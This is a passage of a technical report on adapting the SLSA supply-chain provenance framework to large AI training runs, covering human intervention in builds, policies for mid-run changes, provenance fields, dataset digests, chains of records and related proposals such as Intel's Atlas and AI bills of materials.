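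The system uses fixed-point instead of floating-point arithmetic and simplifies some of the model's functions to keep the proofs manageable. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%. A company using the system would therefore have to adapt its training method, not just add proofs to an existing run. The paper also contains long passages on unrelated subjects, such as recognizing gestures from Wi-Fi signals, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

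The figures still give a sense of the problem's scale. If the example run trains on 10 trillion tokens and every 2,048 tokens take 16.8 seconds to prove, one machine would need about 2,600 years to prove the whole run, and 8,000 machines would need about four months. These estimates are probably far too low, because the proof time is for LoRA, which updates only a small additional set of weights, while pretraining updates all of a model's weights. Proofs may be practical for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, but the pretraining of that model would remain unproved.

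### Did SLSA lose its independent check?

Version 1.0 of SLSA mainly changed what the top level means. A training run can now reach the highest Build level without being hermetic or reproducible, even if the model's provenance leaves out some of its training data. Levels 1 to 3 of version 0.1 did not require hermetic or reproducible builds either, so a training platform could already have aimed for SLSA 3. Even at SLSA 4, a company could have explained why its run was not reproducible.

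Critics of the omission object that the levels now depend entirely on trust in the platform. In *Add verified reproducible builds, maybe as SLSA 5*, Wheeler complained that an early draft of SLSA assumed "magical build systems that cannot be subverted", even though the SolarWinds intruders had just subverted one. Wheeler thought reproducible builds were usually not that hard to achieve, because most problems come from timestamps and arbitrary ordering. *It's like flossing your teeth*, by Fourné, Wermke and colleagues, also cites SolarWinds as the event that drew attention to how much people trust build systems, and presents reproducible builds as a strong foundation for defense.

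Wheeler is right about software like the date library. An independent rebuild of the library would take four minutes and could expose a compromised platform, which no signature from that platform can do. But version 0.1 never required anyone to carry out the rebuild. Producers were only asked to make one possible, and consumers can still ask them for that.

The old reproducibility rule would have given the example run very little protection, because a full rebuild costs about $29 million and even an honest run would probably fail the comparison. The lack of a rule requiring complete dependencies is a bigger loss for training. The company already has digests for its frozen dataset, container images and checkpoints, so listing them all would take little work, and it would make later searches for models trained on poisoned data more reliable. If SLSA's maintainers return to L4, they could require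 everyone to list all inputs and keep the old exception for builds that cannot be reproduced.

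## Complete external parameters and human intervention in a build

Build L3 requires a complete list of external parameters but allows the list of dependencies to be incomplete. SLSA counts the list of parameters as complete when outsiders have no other way of affecting the build. Below L3, a best-effort list is enough.

The rule is strict because an attacker can use any parameter missing from the provenance to change the artifact without changing its record. In one of SLSA's examples, a GitHub workflow accepts compiler flags from whoever starts a build, and an attacker enters a flag that inserts malicious behavior into the program. A verifier rejects the program if the provenance lists the unexpected flag, but if the flag is missing, the record looks the same as that of a legitimate build.

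In the beta version of GitHub's attestations, the provenance did not include values that a person enters when starting a workflow. Engineer in Tokyo warned that an attacker could use these values to attack a build without leaving a trace. A user asked on GitHub for the provenance to include them and pointed out that SLSA's text was ambiguous, because one sentence requires external parameters in all provenance and another requires a complete list only at L3. Version 1.2 still contains both sentences.

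After careful analysis, platforms may omit parameters that do not affect the build, such as a deadline. They may also omit values they set themselves, because a verifier who accepts the provenance already trusts the platform. In the example run, the number of nodes affects the final weights. That number is an external parameter if the training team sets it, but not if the scheduler does.

### Influence after the build has started

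SLSA describes external parameters as inputs that the control plane uses to initialize a build, which seems to leave out anything a person does later. However, under the isolation requirement, the platform must not open any service that allows remote influence unless the provenance captures every interaction with it as an external parameter. L3 therefore allows people to intervene in a running build, provided the platform records it.

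Counting a command that someone types on day 30 as an external parameter stretches the definition somewhat, since the command does not initialize anything. It also means the control plane can't finish the list of parameters on day 1 and has to keep adding to it until it signs the provenance.

The isolation rule in SLSA version 0.1 was narrower. It required only that the build be free of influence from "other build instances", so it did not cover a person who logged in.

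The current rule applies to services that the platform opens, but a build can also open one itself. Actuated, a service that runs GitHub Actions jobs, documents a workflow step that pauses a build and lets a developer log in over SSH. The step is meant for builds that fail for no obvious reason. If a producer left this step in a release workflow, someone could log in and edit the files before each release.

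It is unclear whether L3 would require a record of those sessions. SLSA permits outside influence that the build itself requested, as this one did. But the developer connects through a gateway that Actuated supplies, so the platform arguably opened the service. A verifier could find the step by reading the workflow file, but might have no way to learn what the developer typed.

A training script that accepts instructions over the network raises the same problem. A company that wants a full record has to make its scripts accept instructions only from the control plane. New features can also create unrecorded parameters, and SLSA suggests asking a platform's operator how it will prevent this. The operator may well update the platform during a 60-day run. If the operator adds a button on day 20 that lets staff skip a batch of data, the control plane has to record every use of that button.

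### The project owner who logs in

SLSA's main example of human intervention is a build platform that lets project owners debug a running build over SSH. In this example, an attacker gains an owner's permissions and uses SSH to alter a build in progress.

To attack the date library this way, the thief could take over the volunteer's account on the build platform and start a genuine build of version 2.4, then log in during the four-minute build and replace a source file. The provenance would list the official repository, the correct tag and the correct script. If it listed nothing else, the thief would have tied P to Y, which is the goal in SLSA's definition.

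On an L3 platform, the control plane adds the SSH session to the external parameters before signing. The verifier compares these parameters with the expected values and rejects the file because the session was not expected, whatever the thief did during it. It would also reject the file if the volunteer had logged in for an innocent reason, but the volunteer could build it again without logging in.

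SLSA says that the attacker's "access and/or actions" would appear in the parameters. A record of the access is enough for a verifier that rejects every session, but one that accepts some sessions would need a record of the actions, which is much harder to use. SLSA warns that a list of commands is probably impractical to verify if the commands change with every build. A single command can also download and run a long program.

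SLSA labels this threat "Build L2+", meaning that protection begins at L2, but the solution depends on the L3 rule about complete parameters. At L2, the provenance may omit some external parameters, so a platform could meet L2 without recording the thief's session. The label may be left over from version 1.0 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, which had the same label but no solution. Version 1.1 added the solution.

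Under the general advice that accompanies the example, a project owner "must not have the ability to influence the build process". This is stricter than the example's solution because it would rule out SSH access altogether. L2 prevents an owner from easily rewriting the provenance, but consumers should not rely on it to reveal changes to the build.

Rejection is much more expensive for the example run. Suppose an engineer logs in to one node on day 41 to read an error message. A strict verifier would reject the finished weights, and repeating the run would cost about $29 million. The company could avoid this by having the scheduler remove a faulty node from the job before anyone logs in to it. The engineer could then examine the node without being able to influence the run, and the platform would wipe the node before reusing it.

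### From scripted builds to consistent ones

Version 0.1 dealt with human intervention mainly by limiting what people could do. SLSA's old requirements became stricter with each level.

| Rule in version 0.1 | Levels | What it required | Would the example run meet it, as one build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted build | SLSA 1 to 4 | A script defines every step, and the only manual command is the one that starts it | No, because staff ordered two restarts |
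| Build as code | SLSA 3 and 4 | The platform can trace the build's definition and configuration to text files in version control | Only if all three configurations came from such files |
| All parameters listed | SLSA 3 | The provenance includes every parameter under a user's control | Yes, if the scheduler recorded both changes |
| Parameterless | SLSA 4 | Users can affect the output only by choosing the source location and the entry point, such as a workflow file | No, if staff supplied the new settings when they restarted the job |

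SLSA 1.0 dropped the requirements for scripted builds and build as code, and postponed the parameterless requirement along with the rest of SLSA 4. It instead requires the producer to follow a "consistent" build process so that verifiers know what to expect.

SLSA called the two deleted rules "redundant" in the final release, although two months earlier, in the release candidate, it had counted the removal of "build as code" among the few substantive changes.

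At L3, the deleted rules are nearly redundant. In another of SLSA's examples, a package's official build steps are in a file in its repository, but an attacker sends different steps directly to Google Cloud Build. The verifier rejects the result because the steps did not come from the expected file. SLSA no longer requires the steps to be in version control, but a producer can still make that an expectation. The deleted rules added more at L1 and L2, where the list of parameters may be incomplete. If a person typed the same steps by hand on a hosted platform for every release, the build might now reach L2, but under version 0.1 it would not have reached even SLSA 1.

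According to SLSA, its old model was "overly rigid" about a build's inputs, and many build systems did not fit it. Producers can now use any parameters that a verifier can compare with expectations. A build can take values from a web form or wait halfway through for someone's approval.

Training benefits even more. If the example run is treated as one build, its two manual restarts would have made it fail the lowest level of version 0.1. It can now reach L3, because the current version does not require a build to be scripted or free of human steps.

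SLSA's advice still favors scripts. One of its principles is to trust code rather than individuals, because people can analyze code, whereas individuals make mistakes, lose their passwords and sometimes act maliciously. It also advises producers to move settings out of the parameters and into files next to the source code. Verification is easiest when the parameters rarely change, so producers who vary them more leave more work to the verifier.

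### Two changes in the middle of the example run

Suppose staff cut the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 on day 30 and raise the share of code in the training data from 20% to 30% on day 36. The company could treat these changes in three ways.

The most direct approach is to treat the run as one build and record both changes as external parameters. The provenance would list the original settings and each new value, along with the checkpoint at which it took effect and the person who requested it. A verifier that trusts the platform can also conclude that there was no third change. It can check the values too, because SLSA lets verifiers accept a range if every value in it is known to be safe. For example, a verifier might accept any learning rate up to 0.0003. But SLSA also advises verifiers to reject parameters they do not recognize, so the company would have to tell them in advance that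 such changes could occur.

The company could also keep the settings in a file in its repository. To change the run, an engineer edits the file, a colleague approves the edit, and the control plane reads the new version at the next restart. SLSA recommends that platforms read configuration directly from version control, although the recommendation seems meant for a single reading at the start. The external parameters would contain only the file's location, so they would stay the same for all 60 days. The versions of the file from days 1, 30 and 36 would be resolved dependencies.

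This approach has the advantage that SLSA's Source track covers the file. At Source L4, two trusted people must review every change, and the system that stores the code issues signed records of how each version was created. A verifier could check that both changes went through this process.

But L3 does not require a complete list of dependencies, so the provenance could omit the version from day 30 and still qualify. The company would have to promise a complete list in its platform's documentation. The control plane would also have to read the file, because if the training script fetched it, the platform might have no record of which version took effect.

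Reviewers also need to understand what they approve. A new learning rate is easy to read, but a new dataset may appear in the file only as a different digest. SLSA describes a similar problem in which a reviewer sees only the raw data of an image that contains a malicious message. Its solution is to have the review system display the image. For training data, the review system could list which datasets were added or removed and how each dataset's share changed.

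The third option is to treat the run as three builds, with a new build starting at each change. A verifier can then check whether each build's parameters exactly match those the company declared before that build began, without having to interpret changes made partway through.

The drawback is that the released weights come from the third build, so their own provenance covers only the last 24 days, or 40% of the run. It records the first 36 days only as the checkpoint from which the third build started. That checkpoint is a dependency, so a verifier need not check it, and its SLSA level does not affect the level of the weights. A company could train for 59 days on an ungraded cluster, spend the last day on an L3 platform, and truthfully describe the released weights as L3.

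| Treatment | What a verifier can check | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Record each change as a parameter | Every change that passed through the platform, and whether its value is in an accepted range | Whether anyone reviewed the change |
| Read changes from version control | That the settings came from the official file and that two people approved each version | A version missing from the list of dependencies |
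| End the build and start another | That each build's parameters exactly match those declared for it | Everything before the last change, unless the verifier also checks the earlier builds |

The company would do best to combine the second and third options. It could keep the settings in a reviewed file and start a new build whenever the file changes. It would also have to tell verifiers to reject the weights unless all three builds have L3 provenance and each later build started from the checkpoint of the one before it. This is stricter than what SLSA requires, but software could check three records almost as easily as one.

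### Expectations for a run that happens once

All of these treatments require a verifier to know which values to accept. One could object that nobody can know this for a frontier training run, meaning one of the largest runs at a leading AI company. The objection has three premises:

1. Verification requires expectations.
2. Expectations come either from repetition or from a declaration made in advance.
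3. A frontier run happens only once, and people steer it by judgment as it proceeds.

If all three are true, a verifier has no earlier run to compare with and no reliable plan to check against, so it cannot verify the run.

For the most part, verification requires expectations. Without them, a verifier can detect weights that someone altered after training, but not weights that an insider trained from an unofficial repository on the same cluster. According to SLSA, addressing most of the threats it targets requires a comparison with expectations.

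The premise about where expectations come from is weaker, because a verifier needs expectations only by the time it checks the artifact, which is day 60 in the example run. Someone outside the training team could read the record then, ask why staff made each change, and decide whether to accept it. The premise does fit SLSA's three models, since trust on first use depends on repetition and the other two depend on a declaration.

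SLSA is designed to avoid this kind of manual review because a registry may have to check thousands of packages. A company that releases a few large models a year would have time to spend a day reviewing each one. But reviewers might approve whatever happened, particularly after the company has spent $29 million on the run. SLSA also warns that an attacker may alter the recorded expectations so that a malicious artifact passes, and recommends that two people approve any change to them.

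A frontier run produces its weights only once, but most of the process repeats. The company probably uses the same cluster, scheduler and repository for its smaller runs and its next model, so a verifier can have firm expectations about all three. Even within the example run, 98 of the 100 restarts reused earlier settings.

It is also true that people steer training by judgment. ByteDance's engineers recorded thousands of manual restarts to adjust code or data in three months. But a policy can limit who may change what without predicting the new values. Before day 1, the company could publish a policy like this:

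- The learning rate may only go down.
- The training data may come only from datasets whose digests are on a list that the company froze before the run.
- The share of any dataset may change by at most ten percentage points.
- Two people must approve every change, and at least one of them must be outside the training team.

Both changes in the example run could satisfy this policy, although nobody knew on day 1 that staff would make them. SLSA already allows something similar. Verifiers can accept ranges of values, and those that use trust on first use can have rules about which differences are harmless. To prevent an insider from loosening the limits on day 29, the company could put the policy's digest in a public log before the run.

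The company would also have to enforce the policy for the whole run. In the Source track, a lapse in a control breaks its continuity. If the company applied that rule to its policy and suspended two-person approval for one night on day 35, it could claim unbroken review only for roughly the last 25 days.

Such a policy reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. SLSA permits a range of values only if all of them are safe, and nobody can be sure of that for training data. An insider who knows that one approved dataset contains poisoned pages could propose raising its share from 5% to 15% and give a plausible technical reason. The change would satisfy every rule above, and the reviewer might well approve it.

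Exceptions to a policy are another weakness. SLSA describes a project that requires review for everything except documentation, which lets an attacker hide a malicious program in a file named help.md. A training policy that exempted "minor" changes would allow the same kind of attack. People can also influence a model without changing any setting. If an engineer may roll back to an earlier checkpoint whenever training looks unstable, they can repeat a stretch of training several times and keep the result they prefer. The policy could limit the number of rollbacks, and the control plane could record each one as a parameter.

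Code changes are the hardest to limit in advance. If an engineer finds a bug on day 41 in the program that combines the accelerators' results, no list of permitted values could have included the fix. The policy can only require a second person to read the new code before the scheduler restarts the run.

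## Describing a training run in the SLSA provenance format

A company has to describe a training run in the SLSA provenance format before a verifier can check the run against any policy. SLSA's maintainers designed the format for software builds, but in October 2023 Google's security team argued that it would also fit training, because training is a kind of build.

### Is training a build?

Google argues that training, like a build, transforms input data into output data. Training data is then a dependency, because the process uses it. Models also go through roughly the same stages as programs, from writing the code to publishing the result, so attackers can interfere at the same points. Google concluded that SLSA's existing guidelines apply to training: "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA."

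Chaudhuri and colleagues, in Google's 2024 white paper, define a build as anything that turns input artifacts and parameters into output artifacts. Training a model is a build under this definition, as is cleaning a dataset or shrinking a finished model. Because the definition is so broad, meeting it shows only that training has inputs and outputs to record. Controls designed for compilers may still not work on a training cluster, and the white paper gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

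Tools for versioning datasets are less mature than those for code, so a dataset's contents can change through cleaning or copying while its version number stays the same. People can review a change to code but may be unable to review a large dataset after every transformation. A developer who finds a bug in a date library can just rebuild it, but training is so expensive that many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running process. As a result, inputs can enter a training run by more routes than they can enter an ordinary build.

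Sideloading is the most awkward of these differences to describe in the format. According to SLSA, the build definition should contain everything necessary to initialize the build and begin execution. Data that an engineer adds on day 36 doesn't fit that description, because the run started without it.

Google's 2023 post was also less categorical than the quotation suggests, since it acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. Google also hoped that provenance would help users spot an undertrained model, but SLSA has no standard field for the number of training steps or the model's final error. The claim holds in a limited sense, because a company can describe training without changing SLSA, but somebody has to decide what each field means for a training run.

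### The fields and their training counterparts

SLSA's recommended format builds on in-toto, a framework for signed claims about steps in a supply chain. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the artifacts, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. Every row of the table after the first belongs to the predicate.

| Field | Date library | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Digest of the installable file | Digest of the released weights |
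| buildType | The platform's template for running a build script | The cluster's template for pretraining a model |
| externalParameters | Repository, tag and script name | Repository and name of the configuration file |
| internalParameters | Size of the virtual machine, if the platform chose it | Number of nodes and type of accelerator, if the scheduler chose them |
| resolvedDependencies | The commit and the packaging tool | The commit, container image, dataset and any starting weights |
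| builder | The hosted service | The cluster's production mode |
| invocationId | The run number | A name for the whole run, or a scheduler's job number |
| startedOn, finishedOn | Four minutes apart | 60 days apart |
| byproducts | The build log | The launch log and a list of checkpoint digests |

The released weights should be the only subject, although the format allows several artifacts. A verifier accepts any file whose digest appears in the subject, so if the company listed all 1,440 checkpoints, an attacker could pass off checkpoint 300 as the official model. If the weights consist of many files, the company can use a single digest for the whole list, as the Coalition for Secure AI suggests. A version with the weights rounded to save memory is a new artifact, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend recording separate provenance for it.

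The buildType is a URI that should lead to a document explaining the parameters and how to start such a build. The company has to decide how much this document should cover. A general type, such as "run this container on the cluster", suits every job but gives a verifier no information about training. A narrow type can require a learning-rate schedule and a dataset, but the company may have to revise it whenever researchers change their methods. SLSA recommends leaving anything that is the same in every build to the definition of the buildType, which favors the narrow type.

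*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs only pre-approved training workflows, so far for classification and regression in TensorFlow. It doesn't accept custom scripts, because users might use them to bypass the recording software or falsify its output. The resulting record is easy to interpret, but no laboratory could develop a new language model under that restriction.

The external parameters can list either every setting or only the file that contains the settings. A large run may have hundreds of settings, so listing the file is better. The parameters then give only the file's location, and each version of the file is recorded as a dependency with its own digest.

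The platform may omit internal parameters, but they are useful if someone later discovers that a certain accelerator driver produces wrong results. These parameters can change during a run. If a fault reduces the cluster to 990 nodes for a day, a single node count is wrong for that day, and the details have to go in a log.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe compiling the list of dependencies by adding logging to the software libraries that read datasets and save checkpoints, but a script can read files without using those libraries. Ideally, they write, each job would declare its inputs and outputs in a manifest and run in a sandbox that records every input and output and blocks access to anything outside the manifest. An organization would have to require this of every job. The list should also include any model whose weights the run starts from. A model that only wrote some of the training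 text is a dependency of the dataset and belongs in the dataset's provenance.

The builder field can give the version of each of the platform's components as well as the builder's identifier. It holds only one version per component, so if the company upgrades its scheduler on day 20, a record for the whole run can't properly show both versions.

The invocationId "identifies this particular build invocation", but this run had 101 launches. SLSA lets each platform define the identifier's exact meaning, so the company could use one identifier for all of them. The start and finish times would show that the run lasted 60 days but not when the cluster was idle.

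Byproducts are files that aren't the build's output but that investigators might need. SLSA recommends listing only the intermediate files that are likely to be useful and hard to reproduce. Checkpoints meet both criteria, but 1,440 entries would make the record unwieldy. The company can instead put the checkpoints' digests in one file and list that file.

Companies can also add their own fields, for example to record the final error, but SLSA says that ignoring such a field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. A field that reported a debugging session would break this rule, because a verifier that didn't recognize it would accept weights it should have rejected. The session has to be reported in an external parameter instead, since verifiers should reject parameters they don't recognize.

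### Identifying the dataset

An entry in the list of dependencies can have a location, a digest or both. A location is easy to record, but the data stored there can change. Google's internal catalog reduces this risk by giving every version of a dataset a unique identifier and storing a digest with it. The provenance record then depends on the catalog's accuracy.

A digest of the whole dataset identifies the data more reliably, but it depends on how the files are arranged. If an engineer splits the same text into 20,000 files instead of 10,000, a digest computed over the files changes. Google was considering using Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, to put a dataset into one agreed form before hashing it.

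For the example run, the simplest solution is a manifest that lists the digests of all 10,000 tokenized files. At 100 bytes per line, the manifest is about a megabyte, and its own digest identifies all 60 terabytes of data.

The company could use a Merkle tree to answer questions about single documents. It computes a digest for each document, hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing on the results until one digest, the root, remains. Only the root goes in the provenance. With 10 billion documents, the company can prove that a document is in the tree by supplying about 34 digests, or roughly a kilobyte. Storing the digests of all the documents takes 320 gigabytes, which is small compared with the data.

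If the company sorts the digests first, and an auditor confirms the order, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighboring digests that the document's digest would fall between. But a copyright owner would learn little from such a proof, because a copy that differs by one comma has a different digest and could still be in the dataset.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say that database records a service writes continuously, such as anonymized search logs, may need a more specialized approach. The company could take a snapshot of the records before training and treat it like any other dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training text during the run, so the company can't take a snapshot of that text in advance. The platform could instead save each batch of text and list the digests in a byproduct.

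*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes committing the digests of training datasets to an append-only public log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the records later. For the example run, this would work if the company logged every dataset it might use. The configuration file would then determine how much of each dataset the model saw, including the larger share of code from day 36. The company could still leave a dataset out of the log from the beginning.

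### A record for the whole run

The sample below describes the example run as one build, assuming it started on 1 September 2026. It leaves out two fixed strings that name the in-toto and SLSA formats, and shortens the digests to six characters. In a real record, the buildType and builder would normally be web addresses that lead to documentation.

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-model", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41e0" } }
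  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:pretraining:v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "example/training",
        "configFile": "release-run.yaml"
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "nodes": "1000",
        "acceleratorsPerNode": "8"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "config-day-1", "digest": { "gitCommit": "51d2aa" } },
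        { "name": "config-day-30", "digest": { "gitCommit": "7be904" } },
        { "name": "config-day-36", "digest": { "gitCommit": "c03f18" } },
        { "name": "container-image", "digest": { "sha256": "e86b27" } },
        { "name": "dataset-manifest", "digest": { "sha256": "40fa9d" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "urn:example:cluster:production" },
      "metadata": {
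        "invocationId": "release-run",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-10-31T00:00:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "launch-log", "digest": { "sha256": "2d75c6" } },
        { "name": "checkpoint-digests", "digest": { "sha256": "b19e53" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A verifier can check this record almost as easily as the date library's. The verifier compares the builder, the buildType and two external parameters with its expectations, and can look up the three versions of the configuration file to see who approved them.

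The provenance record describes the history of the run poorly. SLSA defines the list of dependencies as unordered, so only the names the company chose show that the three configurations followed one another. Someone repeating the run from this record could not learn from any standard field which configuration to start with or when to switch. The 100 restarts appear only in the launch log, a byproduct that SLSA doesn't require verifiers to read.

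### One record or a chain

The alternative is a chain of records, in which each segment of training is a separate build with the previous segment's last checkpoint as a dependency. Suppose launch 41 resumes from checkpoint 570 and runs for about 14 hours until a fault stops it. Its record would list checkpoint 584 as the subject, and would include checkpoint 570 and the one configuration file used for that launch among its dependencies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting discussed a similar idea, attestations for individual training steps.

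| | One record for the run | One record for each launch |
|---|---|---|
| When the platform signs | Once, on day 60 | After each launch, about every 14 hours |
| Configuration | Three versions in an unordered list | One version in each record |
| Restarts | In a log that verifiers may ignore | Visible as links between records |
| Effect of losing a record | The weights have no provenance | The chain breaks at one link |
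| What the record for the released weights covers | All 60 days | The last launch, about 1% of the run |

The chain fits SLSA's format better because each record describes one invocation with one set of starting inputs. It also produces evidence during the run, so an insider who wants to misreport what happened on day 10 has to do so before the platform signs that launch's record. The last row shows the danger that a verifier that skips the optional check on dependencies would examine only the final 14 hours and accept the other 59 days without checking them.

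### Verifying 101 segments

If each of the 100 restarts begins a new segment, a careful verifier has to work backward from the released weights:

1. Compute the digest of the weights and find the record that has it as the subject. This is the record for launch 101.
2. Check the signature, builder, buildType and external parameters, as for any artifact.
3. Find the checkpoint from which the launch resumed, and fetch the record that has this checkpoint's digest as its subject.
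4. Repeat the second and third steps until a record shows that training started from scratch.

Once the verifier has 101 valid records and 100 links, it still has to compare the records with one another. They should all list the same run and dataset manifest. The configuration should change only at checkpoints 720 and 864, where staff made their two changes. Each launch should begin after the previous one ended. Software could do all this in seconds, using only the digests of the old checkpoints.

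In the fourth step, a record without a checkpoint doesn't prove that a launch started from scratch, because the list of dependencies may be incomplete even at L3. A company could train for a month on a dataset it wanted to hide, then begin the official chain from those weights and omit them from the list. To prevent this, the buildType should require an external parameter that gives the starting checkpoint or is set to "none". L3 requires the list of external parameters to be complete, so the platform would have to report the true value.

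Another problem is that a launch that fails before saving a checkpoint has no output to serve as a subject, and so no provenance. Every launch in the example run saves at least one checkpoint, but if faults occur at random and a launch lasts 14 hours on average, about 7% of launches will fail within an hour, before saving anything. The next launch resumes from the same checkpoint as the failed one, so the chain looks complete. It would look the same if an engineer had disliked the result of a launch, deleted its checkpoints and tried again. Numbering the launches would expose the gap, and the platform could then explain it with a signed entry in its launch log.

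Few consumers will want to follow 101 links, and the company may not want to publish its configuration files. Instead, one trusted verifier could check the chain and issue a Verification Summary Attestation. This summary can list the digest of every record the verifier examined, and it must identify the policy the verifier used. Consumers need to know the policy because the summary's count of dependencies at each SLSA level can't show that the checkpoints form an unbroken chain.

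The company could avoid reinstalling every node at each restart by keeping the three builds described earlier and issuing a simpler in-toto statement for each launch. It would then have three SLSA records to verify and 101 signed statements as supporting evidence.

### SLSA for Models

Google's 2023 post came with a working example, now part of Sigstore's model-transparency project. The README of *SLSA for Models* describes a proof of concept that produces provenance on GitHub Actions and Google's cloud, where it uses Tekton. The example trains an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. Users choose one of six file formats, three for TensorFlow and three for PyTorch, and the platform generates provenance for the saved file.

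This is ordinary build provenance with a model file as its subject, and the README describes no fields specific to training. The README suggests that a company serving models could check the provenance of every new model before serving it, or use the records to find models trained with a vulnerable version of a framework. The second use works only if the framework version can be found from the record, for example through a commit that lists the packages to install.

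The project shows that a small training job can be treated as a software build, but it provides little evidence about large ones. It leaves accelerators and jobs that take several hours to future work, while the example run uses 8,000 accelerators for 1,440 hours. The project's small job does not need checkpoints, restarts or on-call engineers, which are the parts of a large run that are hard to describe in the SLSA format.

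When TensorFlow saves a model as a directory of files, the project can generate provenance for each file. But the digests in that provenance differ from the one that Sigstore's signing tool computes for the model, so a verifier can't easily tell that the signature and the provenance refer to the same model. The developers postponed support for directories until SLSA has a standard way to handle them for both software and models.

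According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a larger version would need custom reusable "trainers" that support accelerators in order to reach a high SLSA level. These would be comparable to GitHub's reusable workflows. In April 2025, Sigstore still described trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

### Intel's Atlas

*Atlas*, a 2025 framework by Intel Labs researchers, applies the idea of a chain to a model's whole life, from data preparation to deployment. Its threat model is broader than SLSA's and includes dishonest cloud providers and model hubs, as well as producers who misstate their dependencies.

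At each stage, a program called the attestation client hashes every artifact that enters or leaves. The stage's code runs in a trusted execution environment, whose hardware measures the software inside. When the stage ends, the client signs a record of the inputs, outputs and measurements with a key that the environment generated. Each record includes digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back through every stage. An append-only log stores the records along with known good values for comparison.

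The prototype writes its records in the C2PA format instead of using SLSA's predicate, and stores them in a modified version of Rekor. A media industry coalition developed C2PA to trace edits to photographs and video. The client runs in a container next to the training job and follows it through Kubeflow, a system for managing machine learning pipelines.

*Atlas* reports tests on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, a small language model. The other adapted a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions based on two models of about two billion weights each. Training took less than 8% longer in all tests, mainly because of the time spent writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half.

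The researchers call these results preliminary, and the paper gives no running times or cluster sizes. An 8% overhead would add nearly five days to the example run and cost about $2.3 million at the earlier price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour. But there is little basis for assuming the same percentage would apply, because the prototype can't yet coordinate protected environments on several training nodes. It protects data moving between processors and GPUs, but the researchers say support for measuring the GPUs themselves is limited. They add that traditional job schedulers often can't observe jobs in enough detail, which would matter for a company whose provenance depends on its scheduler.

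For simplicity, the prototype also puts its verification service in the same container as the recording software. An outside verifier would want them separated, so that an attacker who compromised one could not also control the other.

*Atlas* could help with long chains because it records how far it has verified a model's history, and later checks can start from that point. An auditor who had verified the example run's first 50 launches by day 30 would need to check only the remaining 51 on day 60. However, Intel Labs warns in *Atlas CLI* that the software is still unstable and not meant for production.

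### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials lists what is in a program. Two standards for such lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover models. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile that records a model's origin, architecture, training details and known risks, and a Dataset profile that records where data came from, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains sensitive information. CycloneDX's ML-BOM lists models, datasets and configurations as components, with digests and links.

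*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares CycloneDX and SPDX and finds that only CycloneDX has a place for the digest of every model file. Only SPDX has fields for the training data's cutoff date and the datasets used in evaluation. Neither has a field for a single digest of the whole model directory, which SLSA provenance would need as its subject.

Researchers disagree about how well SPDX describes data. *TAIBOM* (2025) objects that SPDX treats datasets as static external files and has no proper way to record their structure or role, which seems to conflict with the description of the Dataset profile. *TAIBOM* also criticizes CycloneDX for not showing how datasets relate to each other. The paper proposes signed records for each dataset, grouped into packs and linked to the training configuration. For the example run, this link would show which data went with which configuration,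 which SLSA's unordered list can't do.

Chaudhuri and colleagues doubt that models need a separate bill of materials. They think provenance can hold the same supply-chain information and that the rest usually appears in a model card, a short public description of the model, though they add that this view might change. One advantage of provenance is that SLSA sets rules for who writes it. The format of a bill of materials doesn't show whether it is an accurate inventory or a list that someone typed from memory. However, a bill of materials has room for licenses, intended uses and known biases, which don't fit naturally in a build record. The two can also be used together, since in-toto can carry either as a signed predicate.

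### Proposals for a training standard in 2026

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper without test results, contains the closest thing to a training schema from 2026. It lists proposed in-toto predicates that would record a run's data, code, software environment, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), hardware and timing. It would put facts about safe use, such as file formats and scan results, in a CycloneDX ML-BOM.

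The data entry would include the sampling policy, so it could show the change in the example run's mixture. The paper proposes recording hyperparameters only as digests to protect trade secrets, but this would prevent a verifier from checking whether a learning rate is within an approved range. The protection may also be weak, because researchers tend to choose round numbers. A competitor could hash likely values until one matched, unless the company mixed in a secret random number before hashing.

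Other work is at an earlier stage. OpenSSF (2025) said its AI working group and the Coalition for Secure AI were discussing how to add training data sources and hardware to the OMS signature format. In May 2026, a session at the Open Source Summit (2026) listed end-to-end model provenance as one of the working group's focus areas.

By late November 2026, there was little public sign of a shared buildType for training. Sun and Evans (2026), of the computer maker Dell, wrote in the summary of an October talk that models "remain outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA". They combined SLSA records and Sigstore signatures with hardware measurements and the event logs of existing pipeline software, and reported that their system could detect stages that were unverified or out of order. A company that wanted SLSA provenance for its next training run would therefore have to write its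 own buildType, and each verifier would have to learn what it meant.

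## The draft track for attested build environments

A company's provenance record depends on the machines that did the training, but the Build track does not require checking them. An intruder who alters the platform's master image can therefore compromise a build without affecting its provenance.

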